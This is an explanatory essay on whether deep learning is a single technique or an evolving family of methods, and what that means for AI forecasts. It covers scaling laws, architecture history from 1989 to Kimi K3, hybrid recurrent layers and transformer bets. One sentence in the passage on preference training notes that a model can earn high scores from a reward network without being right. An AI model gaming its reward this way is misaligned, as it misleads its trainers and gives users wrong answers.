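# Is deep learning one fixed technique or a changing family of methods, and what follows for AI forecasts?

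## What is deep learning, and what would make it one technique or many?

Deep learning is a way of building computer systems that learn from examples. Engineers set up a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, and a training program gradually changes those numbers until the network's answers are good enough. Programs that recognise speech, label photographs, translate and play Go work this way. So do large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots. An LLM first learns to predict text, and its developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.

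People disagree about whether deep learning is one technique, and this matters for AI forecasts. Forecasters extend trends in what "current methods" can do, while critics argue that current methods have a ceiling. Both claims are unclear until someone specifies which methods count as current. On the fixed-technique view, deep learning is a definite method whose reach and limits people can judge from today's systems. On the changing-family view, it is a line of methods that keeps taking in new parts, so today's limits may not last.

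### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights (adjustable numbers, also called parameters), adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without that rule, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and a network with many layers is called "deep". *Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, argues that depth helps because each layer can combine features from the layer below into more abstract ones.

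In a lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) described the weights as knobs on a machine. The trainer runs an example through, measures the error, works out which way to turn each knob to make the error smaller, and goes on to the next example until the knobs settle. LeCun compared this to walking in the mountains in fog. The walker cannot see the village in the valley but can feel which way the ground falls most steeply, and goes that way. That is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and a training step subtracts a small multiple of it:

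new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the stride. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody could afford to test the knobs one at a time. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single sweep, by starting from the error at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers.

Nearly everything else can vary. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the fixed plan of the network. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across a whole image, so an edge detector works anywhere in it. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in most LLMs, relies on attention. For each position in a text, attention scores how well it matches other positions,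 turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of what the other positions hold. The task, or objective, is the error measure that training lowers, such as the mismatch between the network's guess at the next word and the real next word. In reinforcement learning, there is no right answer to copy. The system tries things and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The learning rule, or optimizer, determines how each training step changes the weights, and plain gradient descent is the simplest.

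That list describes one training run. A modern LLM goes through several, each with its own data and objective. After training, the model may use test-time compute, which means calculating for longer on a hard question, typically by writing out pages of working. It often runs in a harness, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, a memory and repeated attempts. The training recipe is everything besides the architecture that goes into making the model. An ingredient is any single change to the architecture, the recipe or the way of running the model that later systems may keep.

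### Compute and the scaling law

Researchers measure the work of training, called compute, by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes six operations per weight per token of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The forward run takes two of these operations and the backward sweep takes four. A network of 1.5 billion weights that reads 23 billion tokens once therefore needs 6 × 1.5 billion × 23 billion operations, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

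Those figures are close to the largest in their experiments. They trained networks of many sizes, the smallest with 768 weights, and recorded the loss of each one, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. (A loss of 3 corresponds to giving the right token a chance of about one in twenty.) The loss fell along a smooth curve as the networks, the data and the compute grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of such a curve, which in the usual letters is

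L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets how high above the floor the curve starts, and the exponent a sets how quickly it falls. The exponent is usually small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without a floor and got an exponent of 0.050, which means that ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss at that rate would take about a million times the compute.

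A scaling law holds for the training recipe that produced the points on the chart. Here, the recipe was mostly one kind of transformer, one collection of web text, one way of splitting text into tokens and, for all but the largest models, one optimizer. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depended on the vocabulary and so had no "fundamental meaning". Simon and colleagues say such laws hold within an architectural family, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model because slopes can differ between experimental regimes. The curve therefore estimates how far the loss would fall if developers added compute and changed nothing else. It also covers just one stage of training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that researchers developed the original laws for next-token prediction, and that it is still an open question what laws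 govern newer ways of training and running models.

### Three meanings of "current methods"

The narrow definition of the current method is a transformer that learns only to predict text. A middle definition also includes the reinforcement learning, test-time compute and tools that developers now add to LLMs. The broad definition covers both of these and anything else that learns by passing gradients through layers.

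Four systems show what counts as one technique and what counts as several. AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text predictor, had 1.5 billion weights. The third system is a 2026 reasoning model running inside a harness. It is an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combines a language model with reinforcement learning and search to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a separate program checks every step.

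| System | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | no | no | yes |
| GPT-2 | yes | yes, with nothing added | yes |
| 2026 reasoning model in a harness | no | yes | the network, but not the harness |
| AlphaProof | no | doubtful | the network, but not the search procedure or the proof checker |

AlexNet and GPT-2 are easy to classify. The other two are harder because, although gradients shaped the network in each, programmers wrote the surrounding code by hand, and some of what the system achieves comes from that code. AlphaProof, for example, depends on a checker that works by the rules of formal logic. Some people will call it deep learning with a good tool, and others will call it a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. AlphaProof is also hard to place under the middle definition. It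 has the parts on the list (a language model, reinforcement learning and heavy test-time compute), but it works in one formal language and its search method comes from game-playing programs.

### The case for each view

One reason to call deep learning a fixed technique is that its core has changed little. Bengio and colleagues define it as many layers of activity vectors, with connection strengths learned by following the gradient of an objective. That definition fits the network in each of the four systems. They also say that AlexNet had a few new tricks but was "basically just" the kind of convolutional net that LeCun's group had been developing for years.

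There is also evidence that the parts that do vary matter less than one would expect. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers, whose relative merits for vision were long debated, perform about equally once researchers match the compute, data and training recipe. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical images when they start from the same random noise. If such different networks learn much the same thing, it is reasonable to call deep learning a single method with interchangeable parts.

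Liu and Gore (2026) go further in *Neural Scaling Universality*, arguing that the exponents of the scaling laws are the same for all current LLMs because general features of the set-up fix them, such as the softmax function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Architecture and data would then change only the coefficients. Liu and Gore derive an exponent of one-sixth for compute when developers split it optimally between model size and data, which means that halving the part of the loss above the floor takes 64 times the compute. An ingredient that lowers the coefficient A by a tenth then has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 1.9, at any scale. If they are right, new ingredients shift the curve without changing its shape, so the exponent is a lasting feature of the method. This need not favour pessimists, because the loss may still fall a long way along a curve of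 fixed shape.

This bold claim has only partial support, and Liu and Gore call it a hypothesis. Their formula fits three families of language models well, but all three are transformers learning to predict text, and Liu and Gore admit that the first family spans too small a range of sizes to show much about width and depth. Theorists also disagree about the cause. *High-Dimensional Statistics* reports that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the architecture, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the data barely affect them. Simon and colleagues say that no present theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. Another difficulty is that the curve measures how well a network predicts text, while training a model by reinforcement learning to prove theorems aims to improve something else.

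The changing-family view can start from the same definition, which specifies how the weights change but leaves large questions open: what computation the weights take part in, what counts as an error, and what the system does after training. Bengio and colleagues describe attention as a transformative addition because it let networks choose which inputs to operate on, whereas earlier networks only transformed whatever vectors came in. In the same lecture, they list deficiencies that they think scaling alone cannot overcome. One is that deep learning worked best on perception and was still in its infancy at tasks that take deliberate steps. But the remedies they proposed were new architectures and new ways of training networks. Reasoning models, which write out their steps, arrived about three years later. Someone who holds the changing-family view expects this pattern to continue, with critics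 finding real limits, new methods pushing them back, and the resulting systems still learning by gradients through layers.

Researchers have repeatedly added new methods to deep learning, but that does not guarantee that they will find the next one they need.

In *Differentiable Programming*, a Facebook post of January 2018, LeCun wrote that "deep learning" had outlived its usefulness as a buzz-phrase and proposed "differentiable programming" instead, a name for the family at its widest. The term was already in use, as bonotake's *origin of differentiable programming* (2019) recalls. LeCun conceded that this was little more than a rebranding, but he argued that people had begun to write networks as programs, with loops and conditions that depend on the input, and to train the whole program from examples by gradient-based methods. On that view, asking for the limits of deep learning is a little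 like asking for the limits of software. Flux's *What Is Differentiable Programming?* (2019), however, distinguishes the two, arguing that differentiable programming leads away from deep learning, towards smaller models that make more use of the structure of the problem.

### When does a new method count as new?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offered a way to measure novelty in May 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he lists the landmarks on the road to today's chatbots: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots with training from human feedback in 2022, and test-time compute in 2024. He treats the list as an evolutionary tree. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has a recent common ancestor with every other chatbot and a very distant one with everything else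 that descends from the multi-layer perceptron. Now suppose that LLMs will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. How far back on the tree is the ancestor that LLMs and AGI will share? Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. He reads LeCun as placing the wrong turn at the transformer, well inside deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as wanting deep learning in combination with something else. (He also uses the ages of the landmarks to guess how long a successor might take, which is a separate argument.)

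The tree is an improvement because it turns "we need something new" into a matter of degree, but it handles hybrids badly because a hybrid has two parents. Marcus raised this problem with Alexander in 2022, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* If an AGI were half language model and half CYC, a huge hand-built store of logical facts, the champions of language models would declare victory, and Marcus would feel entitled to declare a moral victory for symbols. The tree also records when a branch split off, but we can infer little from that about how much the new branch could borrow from the old one.

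Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had drawn the line differently in 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" for AGI that people might build without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of it above 10 percent and concluded that safety researchers should begin with the learning methods they already had. His definition doesn't depend on whether a method descends from earlier ones, so a prosaic AGI could have an architecture that nobody had heard of in 2016. The transformer probably counts as prosaic. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning is harder to classify, because there is no agreed test for when a piece of engineering becomes a new idea about intelligence.

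Most of the argument, however, uses the word "paradigm", which comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm was an achievement that a scientific community takes as its model, along with the associated theories, methods and standards. Scientists normally solve puzzles within the paradigm. When too many results do not fit, the field may go through a crisis and adopt a rival, and afterwards supporters of the old and new paradigms do not even agree on which questions are worth asking.

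AI researchers use the word "paradigm" for changes of very different sizes. Bengio and colleagues come closest to Kuhn's sense when they contrast a logic-inspired paradigm with a brain-inspired one, because the two rest on different views of what intelligence essentially is. *High-Dimensional Statistics* uses the word for a small change when it lists in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input, among emerging training and inference paradigms. LeCun has used it for something in between. In posts from July 2021, collected by New Savanna (2021), he explained that he meant new *learning* paradigms, which would no doubt involve gradient-based optimization of complex architectures, "aka 'deep learning'". So when LeCun says that AI needs a new paradigm and an enthusiast says that deep learning will be enough, they may not be disagreeing.

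### What each definition costs

A narrow definition of deep learning allows claims that people can test. In the same 2022 exchange, Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10, exactly like GPT-3 but bigger and with no extras, could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. This test quickly went out of date because the developers of GPT-3's successors added further training, then long reasoning and tools, and nobody has much reason to build the plain GPT-10 it requires. A claim about the limits of such a narrowly defined system can be true without helping a forecaster predict what the systems companies sell next year will be able to do.

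The broad definition still applies as methods change, but almost nothing could count against a claim that uses it. Alexander had offered Marcus a bet about whether AGI would be a "deep learning based model". Marcus objected that the phrase would cover a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms, and that it wasn't clear the phrase excluded anything serious. He was right. A critic could refute "deep learning will suffice" in this sense only by proving it false for every architecture and objective, including those not yet invented, or by waiting for an AGI with no gradient-trained layers. Sceptics who say that deep learning in the broad sense *cannot* reach some capability are also making a claim about networks that do not exist yet.

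The middle definition is the one most people seem to have in mind, but it is also the least stable, because developers keep changing what the phrase refers to. In 2023, "LLMs with tools" meant fairly modest systems. In a 2022 post, Marcus proposed to speak of a paradigm shift if the field moved from simply scaling up to using language models as one component of a larger architecture. Such an architecture might include a memory for symbolic propositions that the system could write to and read from. A reader asked under the post whether a recently published transformer with an external memory already qualified. A 2026 model that keeps notes in files, calls a proof checker and reads back the result comes close to what Marcus described, so he could fairly say that the shift has happened, while a forecaster who uses the middle definition would say that current methods kept improving.

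## What has changed in neural-network methods since the 1980s, and what has stayed?

Fitting an old system with new parts can show how much deep learning has changed. A good candidate is the network that LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. Backpropagation had only recently become popular. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors popularised the method, though others had discovered it earlier, and that LeCun worked with Hinton for a year before joining Bell Labs in 1988. The digit reader was tiny by today's standards, with about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights, and it learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels.

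### A 1989 network with modern parts

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt this network. The original images are probably lost, so he took the same number of digits from a later collection and shrank them to the same size. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on his laptop. He then added modern methods one on top of another and, in a separate experiment, trained the network on more data.

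| Version | Passes through the training data | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 1989 | 23 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rebuild | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| + modern output and error measure | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
| + AdamW optimizer | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| + shifted copies of the images | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |
| Rebuild with 50,000 training images, no modern methods | 100 | 54 | 2.74% |
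| All modern methods and 50,000 images | not given | 24 | 1.25% |

The first change made the results slightly worse. The 1989 network was trained to bring each of its ten outputs close to +1 or −1, with error measured as the squared distance from the target. Karpathy replaced this with probabilities for the ten digits and a penalty based on the logarithm of the correct digit's probability, as in a language model. The network then fitted every training image perfectly but did worse on new ones, which is the classic sign of overfitting, or memorising the training examples. The two most effective additions both reduce overfitting. Shifting each image by up to a pixel creates new examples without collecting more data, and dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so that no unit can depend on any particular other unit. Rectified units, which replace negative values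 with zero, made no substantial difference on their own.

Modern methods cut the mistakes by about 60 percent, and seven times the data cut them by about a third. If those gains had been independent, combining them would have left 21 mistakes, and Karpathy got 24. These counts are too small to support strong conclusions. He tested every change on the same digits, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, and a difference of five mistakes could be due to luck. Still, the gain from better methods was large, and a 1989 laboratory could have achieved it with about four times the training time.

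Karpathy judged that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level". People still build layers and train them end to end by backpropagation, and he guessed that the networks of 2055 would look much the same, only bigger. But his experiment could not show the value of some of the best-known inventions. The miniature vision transformer he tried could not match the old convolutional network of about the same size, and he left out residual connections and normalization because they matter mainly in much larger networks. He thought the most important trend was the move from training a network from scratch for each task to adapting a large pretrained one, which his test could not capture.

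### How networks became deep

LeCun's digit reader was already a convolutional network. It had 9,760 weights and performed about 64,000 multiplications per image, so it used each weight in six or seven places on average. This reuse solved a shortage of data. A network with separate weights for every position would have to learn to recognize a curve separately at each one, and 7,000 images are not enough for that.

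For the next two decades, the main obstacle was training networks with many layers. Backpropagation multiplies slopes together as it moves back through the layers, and the S-shaped units of the time had slopes close to zero at both ends. One common kind, the logistic unit, has a slope of at most one quarter, so ten layers of such units by themselves shrink the signal at least a million times. Another, the hyperbolic tangent, has a slope of up to one, but it also weakens the signal when its input is far from zero. The early layers of a deep network therefore hardly learned. In the 2000s, researchers got around this by training one layer at a time to reconstruct its own input, without labels, and then training the whole stack on the real task. Rectified units made the layer-by-layer stage unnecessary, because their slope is exactly one whenever they are active and so they don't shrink the signal.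 Bengio and colleagues describe it as an "unexpected and pleasant surprise" that such a simple change let people train deep networks directly.

In 2012, AlexNet combined rectified units to speed up learning, dropout to reduce overfitting, and more than a million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected. Alex Krizhevsky also wrote very efficient code for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of identical multiplications at once, which suits both video games and neural networks. AlexNet almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet contest. The computer vision community then quickly dropped its hand-engineered methods, according to Bengio and colleagues.

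Adding still more layers brought a new difficulty. In 2015 a team at Microsoft found that a plain network of 56 layers made more mistakes than one of 20 layers, even on its own training images. Overfitting could not be the cause. The deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and passed the result through its extra layers unchanged, but training failed to find that solution. The team's remedy was the residual connection, which adds each block's input to its output:

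output = x + F(x)

A block that isn't needed can now learn to add zero. The formula also helps the backward sweep. The slope of the output with respect to x is one plus the slope of F, and the added one gives the error signal a direct path to the early layers. With this change the team trained a network of 152 layers. Normalization, whose best-known form also dates from 2015, addresses a related problem. As the weights change, the numbers passing between layers can drift until they are far too large or too small, so normalization subtracts their average and divides by their spread.

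Adam, an optimizer published in 2014, deals with the length of the stride. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all weights, although some have steep slopes and others have shallow ones. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight by

−η × m / √v

A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with consistently large ones. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the weight barely moves. AdamW, which Karpathy used, also pulls the weights gently towards zero.

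### From labelled images to raw text

Language posed a different problem, because sentences vary in length and a word may depend on one far away. The standard tool was the recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that summarises everything read so far. The LSTM of 1997 added gates that control what the state keeps and drops. But a long passage still had to fit into the fixed-size state, and the network still had to process words one after another, which made poor use of chips built for parallel work.

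In 2014 Bengio's group removed one weakness of recurrent translation systems by adding attention, which let the system draw on any word of the source sentence for each output word. The transformer removed another in 2017 by dropping recurrence altogether. During training it handles every position of a text at the same time, and any two words are one step apart. However, the number of word pairs grows with the square of the text's length.

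Neural-network methods have also become less dependent on labels supplied by people. Bengio and colleagues note that a label naming one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits of information. For the thousand categories of ImageNet, that is about ten bits per photograph. Raw text needs no human labels, because a model can train by predicting each next word. From 2018 on, laboratories pretrained transformers on very large collections of text and then adapted them to particular tasks with a modest number of labels. By 2020, users of the largest models could often skip this adaptation and describe the task in the prompt.

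A pretrained model continues text, however, and that is not the same as answering a question. Given a question, it may produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI built its InstructGPT models of 2022 on this. Its staff first trained a separate network to give each answer a score r, with the error measure

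−log σ(r of the preferred answer − r of the other answer)

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between zero and one. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT appeared the same year.

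Human preferences are a weak guide on hard problems, because raters cannot easily check a long proof and a model can learn to get high scores from the scoring network without being right. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way to write long working before it answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. Training rescales these differences, then makes every step of the right attempts more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek applied this to a pretrained model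 without showing it any worked examples, and the working grew longer by itself as training went on. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 percent.

Mixture-of-experts layers let developers add weights to a network without adding much computation. A bigger network usually stores more knowledge, but an ordinary transformer uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token. The idea dates from 1991, long before it was useful for language models. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the rest stay untrained, so developers have to make it spread tokens more evenly.

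Comparing an early LLM with a recent one shows how these ingredients changed the design of a complete model. How much each ingredient improved efficiency is a separate question, which requires measurement.

### GPT-2 and Kimi K3

Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, is one of the strongest open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points on its index at release, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-2 is the 2019 text predictor from the previous section.

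| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | Kimi K3 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the weights change | gradients by backpropagation | the same | unchanged |
| First training task | predict the next token | the same | unchanged |
| Overall plan | a stack of blocks that alternately mix information between positions and process each position | the same | unchanged |
| Mixing between positions | full attention in every layer | Kimi Delta Attention in some layers, a compressed form of full attention in others | partly replaced |
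| Processing at each position | one block that every token uses | 896 experts and a router | replaced |
| Links between layers | residual connections | Attention Residuals | altered |
| Word order | a learned list of numbers for each position | no position numbers | replaced |
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 2.8 trillion | enlarged |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 1 million tokens | enlarged |
| Kind of input | text | text, images and video | extended |
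| Training after pretraining | none | instructions, reasoning and tool use | added |

机器之心's *Kimi K3竟是GPT-2的22580倍，博主「肝」48小时发现* (2026) gives K3's size as 22,580 times that of GPT-2, but this is true only of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. K3 is about 1,900 times the size of the full GPT-2. Computation per token has grown by much less than either number because K3 doesn't use most of its weights at any one time.

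Some of the unfamiliar names describe modest changes. In GPT-2, each layer adds its output to a running total that the next layer receives. With Attention Residuals, a layer can instead draw on the outputs of earlier layers in proportions that depend on the content, so attention now works across the network's layers as well as along the text. K3 doesn't need position numbers because its Kimi Delta Attention layers read the text in order. Raschka (2026) concedes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the design looks complicated, but calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, a smaller model that Moonshot released in autumn 2025.

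Someone who understood GPT-2 would need perhaps a few days to learn K3's architecture. The later stages of K3's training would take longer to learn, because GPT-2 had no equivalent, and they account for most of what makes K3 usable as an assistant or a programmer. Comparing only architecture diagrams would leave them out.

### Recurrence comes back

The most radical change in the table is in mixing between positions, where part of the transformer's central mechanism is gone. Full attention compares about half a million pairs in a text of 1,024 tokens, and about 500 billion in a text of a million tokens. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed the many attempts to avoid this growth and asked whether they might soon end the dominance of models built on attention alone.

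The usual escape is to bring back a fixed-size state like the one in the old recurrent networks. In the simplest version, known as linear attention, the layer keeps a square table of numbers M. Each token has a key k, which serves as a label, and a value v, the content to store. The layer writes the pair into the table by

M ← M + v·kᵀ

and reads it with a query q by calculating M·q. The work per token is the same however long the text is. But a table with 128 columns can hold at most 128 keys that do not interfere with each other, and after that, old and new contents blur. Gated DeltaNet, a method now common in open models, uses two repairs. It first shrinks the old table a little, so that stale contents fade, and then writes only a correction:

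M ← M + β(v − M·k)·kᵀ

The table currently returns M·k for this key, so the term in brackets is the error, and β sets how much of it to correct. If k has length one and β equals one, the table returns exactly v for that key after the update. Kimi Delta Attention refines the method by letting different parts of the table fade at different speeds.

The correction is a step of gradient descent on the squared error between M·k and v. So the layer learns a little while the model processes its input, and the network's own weights were trained by gradient descent on a huge scale. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* mentions this interpretation and shows that almost all the new recurrent layers fit a single equation. State-space layers such as Mamba also fit it, though they came from a different line of mathematics, and Mamba-2 is also a form of linear attention.

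Few developers rely on these recurrent layers alone. A fixed-size table is bad at exact recall, such as finding one telephone number in a long document. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for hybrids that keep some layers of full attention. Kimi Linear has one full-attention layer for every three recurrent layers. Recurrent layers are good at state tracking, which means keeping up with a situation that changes step by step, like the position of a ball under shuffled cups. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) cites theoretical results that pure transformers are limited at such tasks and that recurrent layers help.

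Hybrids spread quickly among open models in 2025 and 2026. Nathan Lambert's *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* (Interconnects) lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4. An earlier wave around Mamba and Striped Hyena in December 2023 had faded, partly because the models did less well when scaled up. The best public test is Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion weights that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026). It is almost identical to Ai2's earlier Olmo 3 except for the architecture, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the new layers better than most comparisons do. Lambert, who worked on the model, reports that Olmo Hybrid needed about half the training compute to reach the same level as Olmo 3.

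Whether a hybrid improves on the standard transformer depends on which recurrent layer it uses. In Ai2's scaling experiments, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers performed best, followed by a network of Gated DeltaNet layers alone, then the standard transformer, and then hybrids with Mamba-2 layers.

Olmo Hybrid also had problems after pretraining. When Ai2 applied its usual post-training, the model gained on knowledge but lost on extended reasoning. Lambert's best guess is that a different architecture needs different training data. Standard software for running models also handled the new layers so poorly that the hybrid took more compute to train by reinforcement learning than the ordinary model. He expected fixes to take three to six months. Moonshot wrote its own fast code for K3 and released it with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and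 infrastructure*. By June 2026, Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* made the cautious general claim that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks.

### The ideas that did not last

The history so far covers only methods that succeeded, which makes progress look easier than it was. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many of the changes that researchers had proposed in the transformer's first three years. They rebuilt more than 40 variants in one code base at Google. Each variant had about as many weights as a standard transformer of 223 million weights, or needed about as much calculation, and all went through the same pretraining on web text. The team then measured how well the variants answered questions, summarised articles and understood language, and trained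 them separately to translate English into German.

Most of the variants brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were usually small changes, used more weights or more time, or came from people who had worked in the same code base. The last group suggests that some published gains depend on undocumented programming details. To check for their own mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the reimplementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

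Critics could fairly object that the team kept the training settings fixed, since a new design may need its own. Still, the test was a good guide to later designs. Among the changes that passed were SwiGLU, which multiplies two transformations of the input together, using one to gate the other; a simplified normalization that skips subtracting the average; and mixture-of-experts layers. All three later became common in large open models.

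Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer ideas. They trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens, once unmodified and once with each of 19 modifications (their count of 20 includes the unmodified model). They also trained the unmodified model three times from different random starts to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six modifications beat the unmodified model's average score over 12 benchmarks by more than this variation. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only two still did, by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points. They then tried the more promising modifications at 3 billion weights, where one of those two broke down in training in all three attempts.

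Attention Residuals, the new links between K3's layers, were among the worst modifications in the study and lowered the average from 48 to 42 percent. Moonshot may still have been right to use them. Zhao and colleagues tested one published variant in a model about two thousand times smaller than K3 and did not tune any method, and the idea may need a larger model or more careful tuning to work. K3's high scores don't show that the links help either, because Moonshot changed many things at once. The Decoder also notes that K3's weaker results in mathematics and cybersecurity could be a sign that it learned partly from the outputs of stronger models. Moonshot claims that the new architecture gives 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute, but this is the company's own figure and covers all the changes together.

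Some methods failed to catch on even though famous researchers backed them. In 2017 Hinton and two colleagues at Google presented capsule networks to fix a weakness of convolutional networks, which can detect an eye, a nose and a mouth without accurately tracking how they fit together. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that a part is present, and its direction represents the part's position and angle. Capsules for parts predict what the whole should look like, and several rounds of calculation strengthen the links between capsules whose predictions agree. Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits, including overlapping ones, but poorly on more varied photographs, and the rounds of calculation made them slow on GPUs. By the early 2020s most vision researchers had moved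 on to better convolutional networks and transformers.

Other ideas worked for years before better ones replaced them. Training a network one layer at a time was central to the revival of deep learning. Bengio and colleagues now consider its effect on optimization much less relevant, although every LLM still uses the wider principle of pretraining. Generative adversarial networks, which pit a network that makes images against one that tries to spot fakes, led image generation for much of the 2010s. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image, then overtook them. The transformer's designers dropped recurrence in 2017, but eight years later several of the best open models were using it again.

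### A bet on the transformer

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, made a public bet with Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face that the transformer would last. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market that follows the bet, Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" still holds the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027.

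Rush explained his bet to Chris Potts (2022) in October 2022, in *Podcast episode*. While preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, he had concluded, rather bleakly, that the innovations were in data, pretraining and various extensions, and that code from 2017 was still roughly right. He bet against the transformer because he was interested in S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still produce something radically new. But he already expected to lose. Very large models take years of planning, so their builders avoid big risks, and once chipmakers design hardware around the transformer, it is harder for other architectures to compete. He called it a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing.

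Forecasters favour Frankle, but by very different margins. Manifold, where people trade with play money, gave him a 64 percent chance in April 2026. On Metaculus, the forecast for a similar question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), was 98 percent in November 2025, based on 19 forecasters, up from 90 percent in February. Both crowds are small, and the gap may also come from the word "transformer-like", which nobody has defined for hybrids. When a trader asked whether mixtures of experts counted, another relayed Rush's answer, which was roughly that they do if the experts are transformers. A question about Jamba, an early hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, got no such answer.

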